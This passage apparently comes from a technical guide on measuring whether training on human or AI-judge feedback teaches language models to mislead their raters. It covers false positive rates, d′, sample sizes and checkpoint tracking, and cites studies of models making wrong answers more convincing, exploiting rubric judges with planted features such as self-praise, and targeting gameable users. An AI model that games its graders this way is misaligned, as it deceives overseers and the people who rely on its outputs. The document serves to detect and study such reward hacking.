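Paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually knows nothing about them, as Williams and colleagues point out. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A panel of paid raters is therefore a poor test of a model that trains on feedback from its own users, especially if it remembers past conversations. Measuring the gap for such a model requires participants who talk to it themselves. The evidence for targeting comes entirely from simulated users, and real users may reveal less about how easily they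 are persuaded.

Reporting the rate separately for groups of raters solves part of the problem. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on simulated users, half of them gameable, and measured the gap in harmful behaviour between the two halves. Larger models had smaller gaps in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84) but larger gaps when users asked a general chatbot for advice (+0.81). A developer therefore can't infer from model size who is at risk, and has to measure the gap on each task. The developer should choose the groups, such as novices and experienced raters, before anyone sees the results, because a search through enough groups will find one that looks misled.

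### When an AI judge may replace people

An AI judge could replace experts, deciding which outputs are right, or raters, predicting which outputs people would accept. A replacement for experts should make as few mistakes as possible, but a replacement for raters has to make the same mistakes they do. If it rejects misleading outputs that people accept, the measured false positive rate will be low even while the training raters are being fooled.

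Overall accuracy is the wrong test for either job because it can hide a high false positive rate. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) examined AI judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of outputs are valid, a judge with exactly those rates is right 89% of the time, yet its false positive rate is 75%. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found a milder form of the same tendency, with three of its four AI judges missing violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. One judge's safety filter also blocked many verdicts on the bad answers, and the false positive rate would leave these out unless someone counted them.

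Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges built on the same Qwen3 model. One of the stronger judges still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

A developer can correct for a judge's errors with the formula given earlier for experts, (q − w) / (s − w), where s and w are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Without the correction, a judge can overstate the correctness of a weak model and understate that of a strong one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates correctness when fewer than 75% of answers are right and understates it when more are.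 The correction works only while s and w stay the same, so the developer has to re-estimate both as the model changes, particularly if training could teach the model to fool the judge.

To replace experts, a judge needs a high true positive rate on right outputs and a low false positive rate on wrong ones. The false positive rate must also be stable across the checkpoints that the developer wants to measure, so the developer should check it on a sample of wrong outputs from each one. The judge should be a different model from the one that supplies the training signal. Eshuijs and colleagues kept the two separate and checked their evaluation judge against three people.

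To replace raters, the judge has to accept the same wrong outputs as people do. Equal acceptance rates don't guarantee this. If people and the judge each accept 40 of 100 wrong outputs independently, they would both accept only about 16 of the same ones. The judge also has to follow changes in the raters' errors. If people accept 30% of an early checkpoint's wrong outputs and 50% of a later one's, while the judge accepts 30% of both, it can't replace them, even if it matched them well at the start.

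## Calculating whether raters are being misled

After raters judge outputs from two checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), the developer can calculate correctness, the true positive rate and the false positive rate for each. If training has made wrong outputs more convincing, the false positive rate should rise. But it can also rise because raters have become more lenient, because the model now makes different mistakes, or by chance. Mistakes in the answer key can raise it too, so the developer should recheck the key first.

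### Splitting up a rise in approval

As the example of a hundred outputs showed, the approval rate equals correctness × true positive rate + (1 − correctness) × false positive rate. Statisticians have long used this equation to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. Suppose two models both start with an approval rate of 55% and reach 65% after more training:

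| | Correctness | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, before | 50% | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Model A, after | 60% | 90% | 27.5% | 65% |
| Model B, after | 50% | 80% | 50% | 65% |

Model A has improved, while Model B's wrong answers have only become more convincing. To find out how much each change contributed, the developer can average the before and after values and use:

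change in approval = change in correctness × (average true positive rate − average false positive rate) + average correctness × change in true positive rate + (1 − average correctness) × change in false positive rate

Rater approval rises by ten points for both models. For Model A, more right answers add 5.6 points. Raters also accept right answers more often, which adds 5.5, and detect wrong answers better, which subtracts 1.1. For Model B, the whole gain comes from approval of wrong answers.

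Measuring the raters' two rates only once, before training, would take less work, but the earlier correction formula would then overestimate correctness for both models. At 65% approval, it would give (65 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 70%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large this mistake can get. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, with AI judges marking the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The gap between the judge's true and false positive rates was 38 points on Qwen's answers and only 9 on Gemma's, so no single set of rates could suit both. Two checkpoints of one model have more in common than Gemma and Qwen do, but the developer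 can't assume the raters' error rates are the same for both, because a change in those rates is what the developer is looking for.

### Leniency and lost discrimination

Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, separates raters' leniency from their discrimination, or how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones. It assumes that each output looks right to the rater to some degree. Right outputs look better on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater accepts every output that looks better than some threshold, and more lenient raters have lower thresholds.

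The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.52 for 30%. d′ is 0 when raters accept right and wrong outputs equally often.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | d′ |
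|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37 |
| Leniency rises | 90% | 46% | 1.28 + 0.10 = 1.38 |
| Wrong outputs look better | 80% | 50% | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |

If raters go from accepting 80% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones to accepting 90% and 46%, they have become more lenient but still tell right from wrong about as well as before, with d′ near 1.4. If the rates instead become 80% and 50%, raters accept right outputs as often as before, but wrong outputs have come to look more like right ones. Subtracting one rate from the other would be misleading because the difference falls from 50 points to 44 in the first case, where only leniency has changed.

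*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used d′ to answer a similar objection about people. Analysts had practised spotting AI-generated images on 50 fakes and only seven real images, so they might simply have learned to answer "AI" more often. After practice, d′ rose by 0.36, while the shift toward answering "AI" was small and not statistically significant.

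Accuracy can also fall when discrimination doesn't. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges check restaurant recommendations that were either right or contained one planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of the checks the recommending model claimed to have made. As these accounts became more detailed, the judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They still accepted almost none of the wrong recommendations, but the share of right ones they accepted fell from 61% to 40%. Their d′ started at 2.4 and ended at 2.7, so they had become stricter without becoming worse at telling right from wrong.

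Those d′ values are less exact than they look. When raters accept all or none of a group of outputs, z is infinite. The usual fix is to replace each rate with (accepted + 0.5) / (total + 1), as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. The judges who saw detailed accounts rejected all of roughly 285 wrong recommendations, which gives a d′ of about 2.7 after the fix. If they had rejected 20 out of 20, d′ would have been about 1.7. When raters make almost no mistakes of one kind, a developer should report the two rates and put little weight on d′.

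Wen and colleagues did not report d′ for their experiment, but their published results are enough for a rough estimate. The error and false positive rates, combined with the correctness levels given earlier, determine the true positive rate.

| Set-up | d′ before training | d′ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Reading, general reward model | 0.5 | 0.1 |
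| Programming | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Greater leniency alone can't explain drops this large. The negative value means that raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The estimates combine false positive rates from questions that both models got wrong with error rates from all questions. However, the changes in true positive rate estimated earlier by a different method give values within 0.1 of these.

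Looking only at the direction of the two rates is less reliable. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) suggests that two rates rising together usually indicate a change in bias, while more false positives with fewer true positives indicate lost discrimination. But if the true positive rate rose from 80% to 85% and the false positive rate from 30% to 55%, d′ would fall from 1.37 to 0.91, so raters would be both more lenient and worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

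The model may be misleading raters even if d′ stays steady. If training makes every output sound more authoritative, and this makes correct and incorrect outputs more convincing by the same amount, raters will approve more of both, just as they would if they had lowered their standards. The rise in approval rates to 90% and 46% fits either explanation. To tell them apart, a developer has to find out whether the raters themselves have changed, for example by showing them old outputs again.

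### Using confidence ratings to check d′

The formula for d′ assumes that raters' impressions of right outputs vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. If they don't, a change in leniency alone can alter d′. The developer can detect this problem by collecting confidence ratings and using them to calculate the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs at several levels of strictness. A five-step scale, for example, has four possible cut-offs for acceptance.

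In the table below, raters' impressions of correct outputs vary 25% more than their impressions of incorrect ones. Every row covers the same raters and outputs.

| What counts as acceptance | True positive rate | False positive rate | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain it is right | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| At least 75% confident | 66% | 16% | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| At least 50% confident | 79% | 31% | 1.3 | 1.33 |
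| At least 25% confident | 88% | 50% | 1.2 | 1.33 |

Raters who had only become more lenient, moving from one row to another, would seem to have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If wrong outputs varied more than right ones, growing leniency would instead make raters seem to improve, which could hide a real decline.

The last column is a corrected measure that Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, recommend:

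d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(true positive rate) − s × z(false positive rate))

Here s, which is 0.8 in this example, is the spread of impressions of wrong outputs divided by the spread for right ones. The developer estimates s by plotting z of the true positive rate against z of the false positive rate for each cut-off and taking the slope of the line.

Levi and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments on memory tests, in which people say whether they have seen an item before. Each participant took a test under two conditions, with equal discrimination but different leniency. A sound measure should find a difference in discrimination in only 5% of such experiments. With the unequal spread in the table, which is typical of memory tests, d′ found one nearly every time once an experiment had 100 participants and 256 trials per condition. Collecting more data increased the error rate because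 d′ itself produced the false difference, and more data made that difference easier to detect. With d_a, the rate mostly stayed near 5%.

That evidence comes from simulated memory tests, and raters' impressions of AI outputs may have a different spread. The corrected measure also assumes bell curves, and it did worse in simulations that used other shapes. But confidence ratings take little effort to collect, so the developer may as well check the spread. On a graph of true against false positive rates, a higher curve means better discrimination, and movement along one curve means a change in leniency. As *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* argues, comparing whole curves is safer than comparing single points.

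The ratings need only be in the right order, so it matters less that Wen and colleagues' five steps can't be read as true probabilities. But the ratings must also add information to the verdicts, and some add almost none. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one judge's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

A developer can also test d′ directly. *Represented but misread* (2026) had language models judge whether an AI or a person had written a text, and told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. The stated percentage should change how readily a model answers "AI", but not how well it tells AI texts from human ones. A developer could similarly tell human raters that different percentages of the outputs are right, and distrust d′ if it changes with the stated percentage.

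### The changing mix of errors

The false positive rate can rise even if no wrong answer has become more convincing and no rater has changed. As a model improves, it usually stops making easy mistakes first, and those are often the ones that raters catch. Suppose raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. The model gives 10,000 answers before further training and 10,000 after it:

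| | Wrong on easy questions (accepted) | Wrong on hard questions (accepted) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,400 (280) | 600 (360) | 640 of 2,000, or 32% |
| After | 150 (30) | 600 (360) | 390 of 750, or 52% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, can rise even when the model has only improved. Easy questions account for 70% of the errors before training and 20% after. This change alone raises the rate by 20 points, although correctness has risen from 80% to 92.5% and raters accept fewer wrong answers in total. Switching to d′ doesn't help, because if raters accept 80% of right answers throughout, d′ falls from 1.31 to 0.79, just as it would if they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

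The higher rate still matters to anyone who relies on the raters, because they now miss about half of the remaining errors. But it isn't evidence that training taught the model to persuade. To test for that, the developer has to hold the mix of errors steady.

### Three ways to hold the mix steady

| Remedy | What it holds steady | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Use only questions that both models get wrong | The questions | These questions are harder than average, and the errors on them may differ |
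| Compare within levels of difficulty | The share of easy and hard errors | Difficulty may still shift within each level |
| Use a fixed set of errors | The errors themselves | New errors from training are missing |

Wen and colleagues compared the models only on questions that both got wrong, which suits the reading task particularly well. Each question had only one wrong option, so both models were defending the same wrong answer and only their arguments could differ. On open-ended tasks, two answers can be wrong in different ways. If a program used to crash immediately and now fails on a single rare input, raters will accept it more often, but it is also closer to being right. Limiting the comparison to questions both models got wrong would count that progress as misleading raters.

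Restricting the questions also leaves out everything the trained model learned to answer, so the result describes only the hard questions, and that set gets harder as the model improves. A developer comparing ten checkpoints would have to use either only the questions that all ten got wrong, which may be very few, or a different set for each pair.

The size of this effect in Wen and colleagues' experiment can be estimated from their totals. When correctness is steady, adding the change in approval to the change in rater error cancels out the right outputs:

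change in false positive rate = (change in approval + change in error) / (2 × (1 − correctness))

Over all wrong outputs, this gives rises of about 22 points for the task-specific reading set-up, 17 for the general one and 22 for programming. On the matched questions, the rises were 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. Matching made the general reading result noticeably larger and the programming result slightly smaller, but the rises are large with or without it.

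Comparing within levels of difficulty keeps more of the data. The developer calculates a false positive rate for each level and combines the rates using the starting model's mix. In the example above, this gives 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60%, or 32%, for both checkpoints, which removes the false alarm. The levels must come from something other than the raters' verdicts on these outputs. If "hard" meant "raters accepted the wrong answer", any newly convincing errors would move into the hard group and the calculation would hide them. A better basis is how often people without a time limit, or a range of other models, answer the question correctly. Even then, how hard a question is to answer may differ from how hard its errors are to spot. Easy questions also produce few wrong answers late in training, so the rate for that level becomes imprecise.

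A developer can detect changes in the raters by having them judge the same fixed set of wrong outputs each time. Chen and colleagues used planted errors in this way, changing only what the judges saw alongside them. If raters accept 30% of the fixed errors at first and 36% later, they have probably become more lenient, and the developer should attribute about six points of any rise in the acceptance rate to that. The set can't be used to tell whether the model's new errors are more convincing, because it doesn't contain them. The second round needs different people from the same pool, because raters may remember outputs they have already seen.

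The remedies work best together. A developer can compare matched questions or difficulty levels to study the outputs, and mix in a few dozen fixed errors to study the raters. If the matched rate rises by 20 points and raters accept the fixed errors as often as before, the outputs are the most likely cause.

Selecting outputs because training changed them creates a new bias. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images, and measured failures only among outputs that scored higher on the training signal than the starting model's outputs did. The failure rate among these outputs was often higher than the rate over all outputs, and they conclude that training was creating new failures. But the starting model may have failed on some of the same questions with a lower score, and the measure doesn't rule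 this out. A developer who looked only at wrong answers that had newly won approval would find that approval of those answers had risen in any model, because they were selected for that rise.

### How many wrong outputs to collect

Only wrong outputs count towards the false positive rate, and a good model produces few of them. Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise from 30% to 40%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real (the study's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For two separate groups of wrong outputs, the number needed in each is:

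n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (b − a)²

Here a and b are the two rates and p is their average. With 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35, n comes to 356.

| Rise to detect | Wrong outputs per checkpoint | Rated outputs if the model is 50% correct | Rated outputs if the model is 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 93 | 186 | 930 |
| 30% to 40% | 356 | 712 | 3,560 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,377 | 2,754 | 13,770 |

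Wen and colleagues had about 100 wrong outputs per model on the matched questions. That was enough to detect a rise of 20 points in the share raters approved, which is roughly what they found. In a simple comparison of that size, a rise from 30% to 40% would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. So a small study that finds no significant rise is weak evidence that raters aren't being misled.

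Instead of having raters judge all 3,560 outputs, a developer with an answer key can use it to find the 356 wrong ones and have raters judge only those and a similar number of right ones. The mixture has to be the same for both checkpoints, because raters can become more suspicious when many outputs are wrong. Without a key, the developer has to use unfiltered outputs and have experts find the errors, which is much more expensive.

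The same sample gives a usable estimate of d′. If raters approve 80% of 356 right outputs and 30% of 356 wrong ones, d′ is 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.17 to 1.57. With 100 of each, the interval is about 1.0 to 1.75, which is too wide to detect anything but a large change.

### Repeated raters and repeated items

These sample sizes are large enough only if every verdict is independent, but a trusting rater makes the same kind of mistake many times. If each rater judges m wrong outputs, and the correlation between one rater's verdicts is r, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 20 outputs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the required sample grows from 356 outputs to nearly 700. Hiring more raters and giving each fewer outputs reduces this increase.

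Asking several people to judge the same output adds less information than the number of verdicts suggests, because their verdicts are usually correlated. Suppose three raters judge each of 356 wrong outputs, and their verdicts on an output have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,068 verdicts are then worth about 534 independent ones, so tripling the number of verdicts gives only 50% more information. Money is usually better spent on more outputs. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 verdicts, but on only 19 recommendation tasks. They therefore treated the task as the unit of analysis and checked that leaving out any one task barely changed the result.

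Differences between raters also lower d′ when a developer pools their verdicts. Suppose a lenient rater accepts 92% of right outputs and 51% of wrong ones, and a strict rater accepts 49% and 8%. Each has a d′ of about 1.38, but the pooled rates of 70.5% and 29.5% give 1.08. If the mix of lenient and strict raters differs between checkpoints, d′ can change for that reason alone. Each rater should therefore judge equal numbers of outputs from both checkpoints. With two sets of questions, half of the raters can see the old checkpoint's answers to the first set and the new checkpoint's answers to the second, and the other half can see the reverse. The intelligence analysts' study balanced its image sets this way so that differences in difficulty cancelled out.

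The bootstrap is a simple way to put a range around the change in the false positive rate. The developer draws a new sample of questions from the original ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the change, and does this a thousand times or more. The range is the middle 95% of the results. If both checkpoints answered the same questions, the developer should keep both answers with each question drawn, as Fiedler recommends. Raters need resampling too. Wen and colleagues' t-tests allowed for differences between raters but not for a few unusual questions that many raters saw.

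Testing many checkpoints at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%. Resampling also doesn't account for differences between training runs. To show that a training method misleads raters, and not only that one model does, a developer has to train several models with it and treat each model as a single observation.

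## Tracking approval and correctness through training

Comparing a trained model with its starting version can show that raters now accept more of its wrong outputs, but not when that began or whether the model was still improving at the time. A developer who measures several checkpoints can see both, and can stop training or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### The procedure

1. Before training starts, set aside hidden tasks that have an answer key, and write down what will count as an alarm.
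2. Save the starting model, then a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. Have every checkpoint answer the same hidden tasks, with the same prompts, length limit and sampling settings.
4. Score all the outputs with one saved version of the training signal.
5. Have blinded raters from the training pool judge the outputs.
6. Mark the outputs with the answer key and calculate the raters' true and false positive rates.
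7. Plot the training signal, the approval rate and correctness against the amount of training.

These invented figures show what a run might look like:

| Checkpoint | Training signal | Approval rate | Correctness | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 63% | 60% | 85% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 67% | 66% | 86% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 70% | 70% | 87% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 72% | 71% | 87% | 35% |
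| 4 | 1.8 | 74% | 70% | 88% | 41% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 75% | 68% | 88% | 48% |
| 6 | 2.3 | 76% | 66% | 88% | 54% |

The training signal and the approval rate rise at every checkpoint, but correctness peaks at the third, halfway through training, and ends five points lower. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would see a six-point gain in correctness and might decide that training had worked.

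The approval and correctness curves can separate without correctness falling. Yao and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about charts, rewarding it only for the format of its answers. The training signal grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

Training steps are the simplest horizontal axis, but a step changes the model more in some runs than in others. The usual alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, the developer samples outputs from the checkpoint and averages the logarithm of (probability under the checkpoint ÷ probability under the starting model). The divergence is zero when the two models are identical.

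### How the gold score rises and falls

This way of plotting training comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every point, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a smaller model's score (the "proxy" score) and recorded the large model's score (the "gold" score).

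The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the model writes n outputs and the researcher keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, these curves fit the results:

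best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data. A larger α means a bigger early gain, and a larger β means the gain wears off sooner. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a reinforcement-learning run would reach its largest gain (1.36) at d = 2.7 and be back where it started at d = 7.4.

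Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. They found no good formula for the proxy score.

They also found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so distance on such a plot can't be used to compare methods. A penalty on distance had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the position of the peak must depend on how many human comparisons went into the proxy, so a developer who collects more ratings can't assume that the old stopping point still applies. *Scaling Laws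 for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model.

All of these studies used a model as the gold standard. Studies of direct preference training used GPT-4 as the judge, and the original experiment treated its gold reward model as correct by definition. The falling gold curve therefore shows that the proxy diverged from the model it was trained to imitate, but not whether that model could itself be misled. Gao and colleagues say they did not capture the errors of human labellers who choose outputs that only appear to match what they want. If training misleads raters, their approval will keep rising with the proxy score while the gold score falls.

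### Why one frozen judge must score every checkpoint

Developers often change the scorer during a run. They retrain the reward model on fresh ratings, edit the AI judge's instructions or move to a newer version of the judge. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, partly because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. If the scorer and the outputs change together, the developer can't tell which one caused a change in the scores. To use the newer scorer, the developer has to rescore every earlier checkpoint with it.

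In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well-organized", and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to decline. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%.

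They argue that judge bias alone can't explain this. A judge that is always too harsh or too generous by the same amount shifts its whole curve up or down, but can't make it fall while the other curve rises. This reasoning only works if the judge stays the same throughout, and they concede that it doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change as the model's outputs change.

A frozen judge's error rate can still change during training. If the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, the judge's false positive rate rises and its scores will understate any decline in quality. A fall in a frozen, independent judge's score is therefore better evidence that quality has declined than a flat score is that quality has held steady.

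### Zhou's experiment on grade-school mathematics

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far a frozen judge's error rate can move. The main experiment used a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them itself. Training pushed the model towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Neither the training nor the judge's prompt included the exact-match answer key.

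Zhou also told the model to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left plenty of wrong answers to study. These are the results on 1,319 test questions, averaged over three training runs:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the AI judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Correctness | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Difference | 51 points | 74 points |

More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge was already very generous. Training added the other 23 points.

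In this set-up the judge is the model being trained, so the rise could have come from the judge becoming more lenient. To check this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge mark the wrong answers to a subset of 128 questions from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The rate rose from 44% to 93% for the version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and from 60% to 89% for the version with 14 billion. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the model had not simply stopped making its easy mistakes.

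The published rates can also be used to calculate d′, which measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. In one run on the full test set, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers before and after training, while its false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. Its d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.5, which greater leniency alone can't explain.

Other judge models also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Google's Gemma accepted 76% of them before training and 92% after, and Meta's Llama went from 48% to 57%. A panel that approved an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it went from 44% to 55%. Rewarding the model for satisfying that panel raised the panel's false positive rate more, from 41% to 73%.

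Zhou also ran an oracle-reward control, which used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one point. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's verdicts, not by preference training in general.

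There are good reasons to doubt that the 74-point gap is typical. The gap can't exceed the share of outputs that are wrong, because approval can't exceed 100%, and Zhou chose conditions in which about 80% were wrong. When the models could reason before answering, their accuracy started between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was between 9 and 13 points. The experiment also used no human raters, who might notice arithmetic slips that a quick AI judge misses, or miss others that it catches.

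Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma, training it five times with different random seeds. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise. A developer who had done only one of those two runs would have concluded that the method was safe, which is why developers shouldn't rely on a single run.

### Finding the gap without training

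Before paying for a training run, a developer can preview the gap more cheaply with best-of-n sampling. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them. When the judge's favourite of the 16 replaced a randomly chosen program, the gap between the share of programs the judge approved and the share that passed hidden tests grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap also depended heavily on the judge's instructions, so freezing a judge has to include freezing its prompt. A Llama judge's approval rate for its favourites was 11 points below their true pass rate with strict instructions and 72 points above it with lenient ones.

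Gozel repeated this search for 12 rounds on the four small Python tasks whose hidden tests are described in the section on answer keys. In each round, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs, and the two highest-scoring became the starting point for the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests available to the search, and half came from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, running in a widely used evaluation package with its documented settings.

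On the interval-merging task, the judge accepted 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in a second. All of these passed every visible test and failed the hidden ones. They merged intervals that did not touch, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). The judge found the faulty line and correctly described what it did, then cited that behaviour as its reason for a perfect score. On a duration-parsing task, 37 of 96 programs in one run and 41 of 96 in the other were wrong but scored highly, though the search had found correct programs by the last round. The other two tasks were too easy for a gap to appear.

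Gozel then tested a defence that had worked for Zhou, in which the judge first writes its own answer and accepts an output only if the two match. In Zhou's experiment, this cut the false positive rate on the trained model's wrong answers to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the judge was only instructed to recompute the answer. On the interval task, it removed the problem in both of Gozel's runs, with 0 of 96 programs wrongly accepted. On the duration task, it made the problem worse, with 50 and 75 wrong programs scoring highly in the two runs. The judge's own solution to that task was wrong, and in one run the search settled on programs that scored 0.99 but were only as correct as that solution (0.667 on the hidden tests).

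A judge that answers first is in effect writing an answer key, so it needs the same checks as any other answer key. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems once it was allowed to reason, which explains its success. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts. If that is its real success rate, it had about a one in nine chance of writing a correct solution in both of Gozel's runs, so the clean result may be partly luck. The smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the task in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. A developer can run this test on any judge before relying on it, and it cost Gozel a few pence.

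The experiment is tiny, with one family of judges and two runs of each main condition. Gozel's commercial interest in assessing evaluators is a reason for caution about this finding too. But the central result, that search finds whatever the judge wrongly accepts, agrees with Zhou's.

### Training against rubrics, with a clean judge for comparison

Medical advice and other open-ended work lack the answer keys available for grade-school sums and short programs, so training usually uses rubrics and the training signal depends entirely on an AI judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) designed the training so that the judge's flaw was known in advance. One AI judge scored each output against the rubric, which gave the clean score. A second looked for a particular feature, such as certain words, a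 blessing or praise for the answer itself, and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found it. The researchers trained the model on the total and recorded the clean score separately.

Eight training runs of Qwen3-4B paired each of four kinds of bonus with each of two datasets, one of medical questions and one of instructions to follow. In six runs, the total score, including the bonus, kept rising while the clean score, without it, stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never took up the rewarded feature, possibly because the feature was too rare in that kind of writing for the model to discover. The damage also appeared on a separate medical benchmark, where the starting model scored 42.8, a model trained on the clean score alone scored 47.4, and one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1.

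The researchers dated the start of the problem to the first training step at which two smoothed signals were both high. One was the gap between the total and the clean score, and the other was the share of high-scoring outputs that contained the rewarded feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Requiring both signals makes a chance rise in one less likely to set the date. The date can still depend heavily on the thresholds, and in one run it ranged from step 301 to step 443.

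The six starting points for exploiting the judge ranged from step 68 to step 478. Three came before step 120, so a developer who first looked at step 200 would have found those models already exploiting the judge. Exploitation started earlier with features that had tended to appear in successful answers during the first 60 steps, because ordinary training reinforced them along with the good answers. This is a reason to save more checkpoints early in a run.

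The clean score excludes only the planted bonus. Qwen3.5-27B did both judging jobs, so any flaw in its judging would affect the clean score too. Ordinary developers also don't know which feature to count, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training logs and compares early outputs with late ones. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Monitors that read the model's reasoning from one training step at a time missed the problem in three of the six runs, which suggests that the change is easier to see by comparing checkpoints than by examining one alone.

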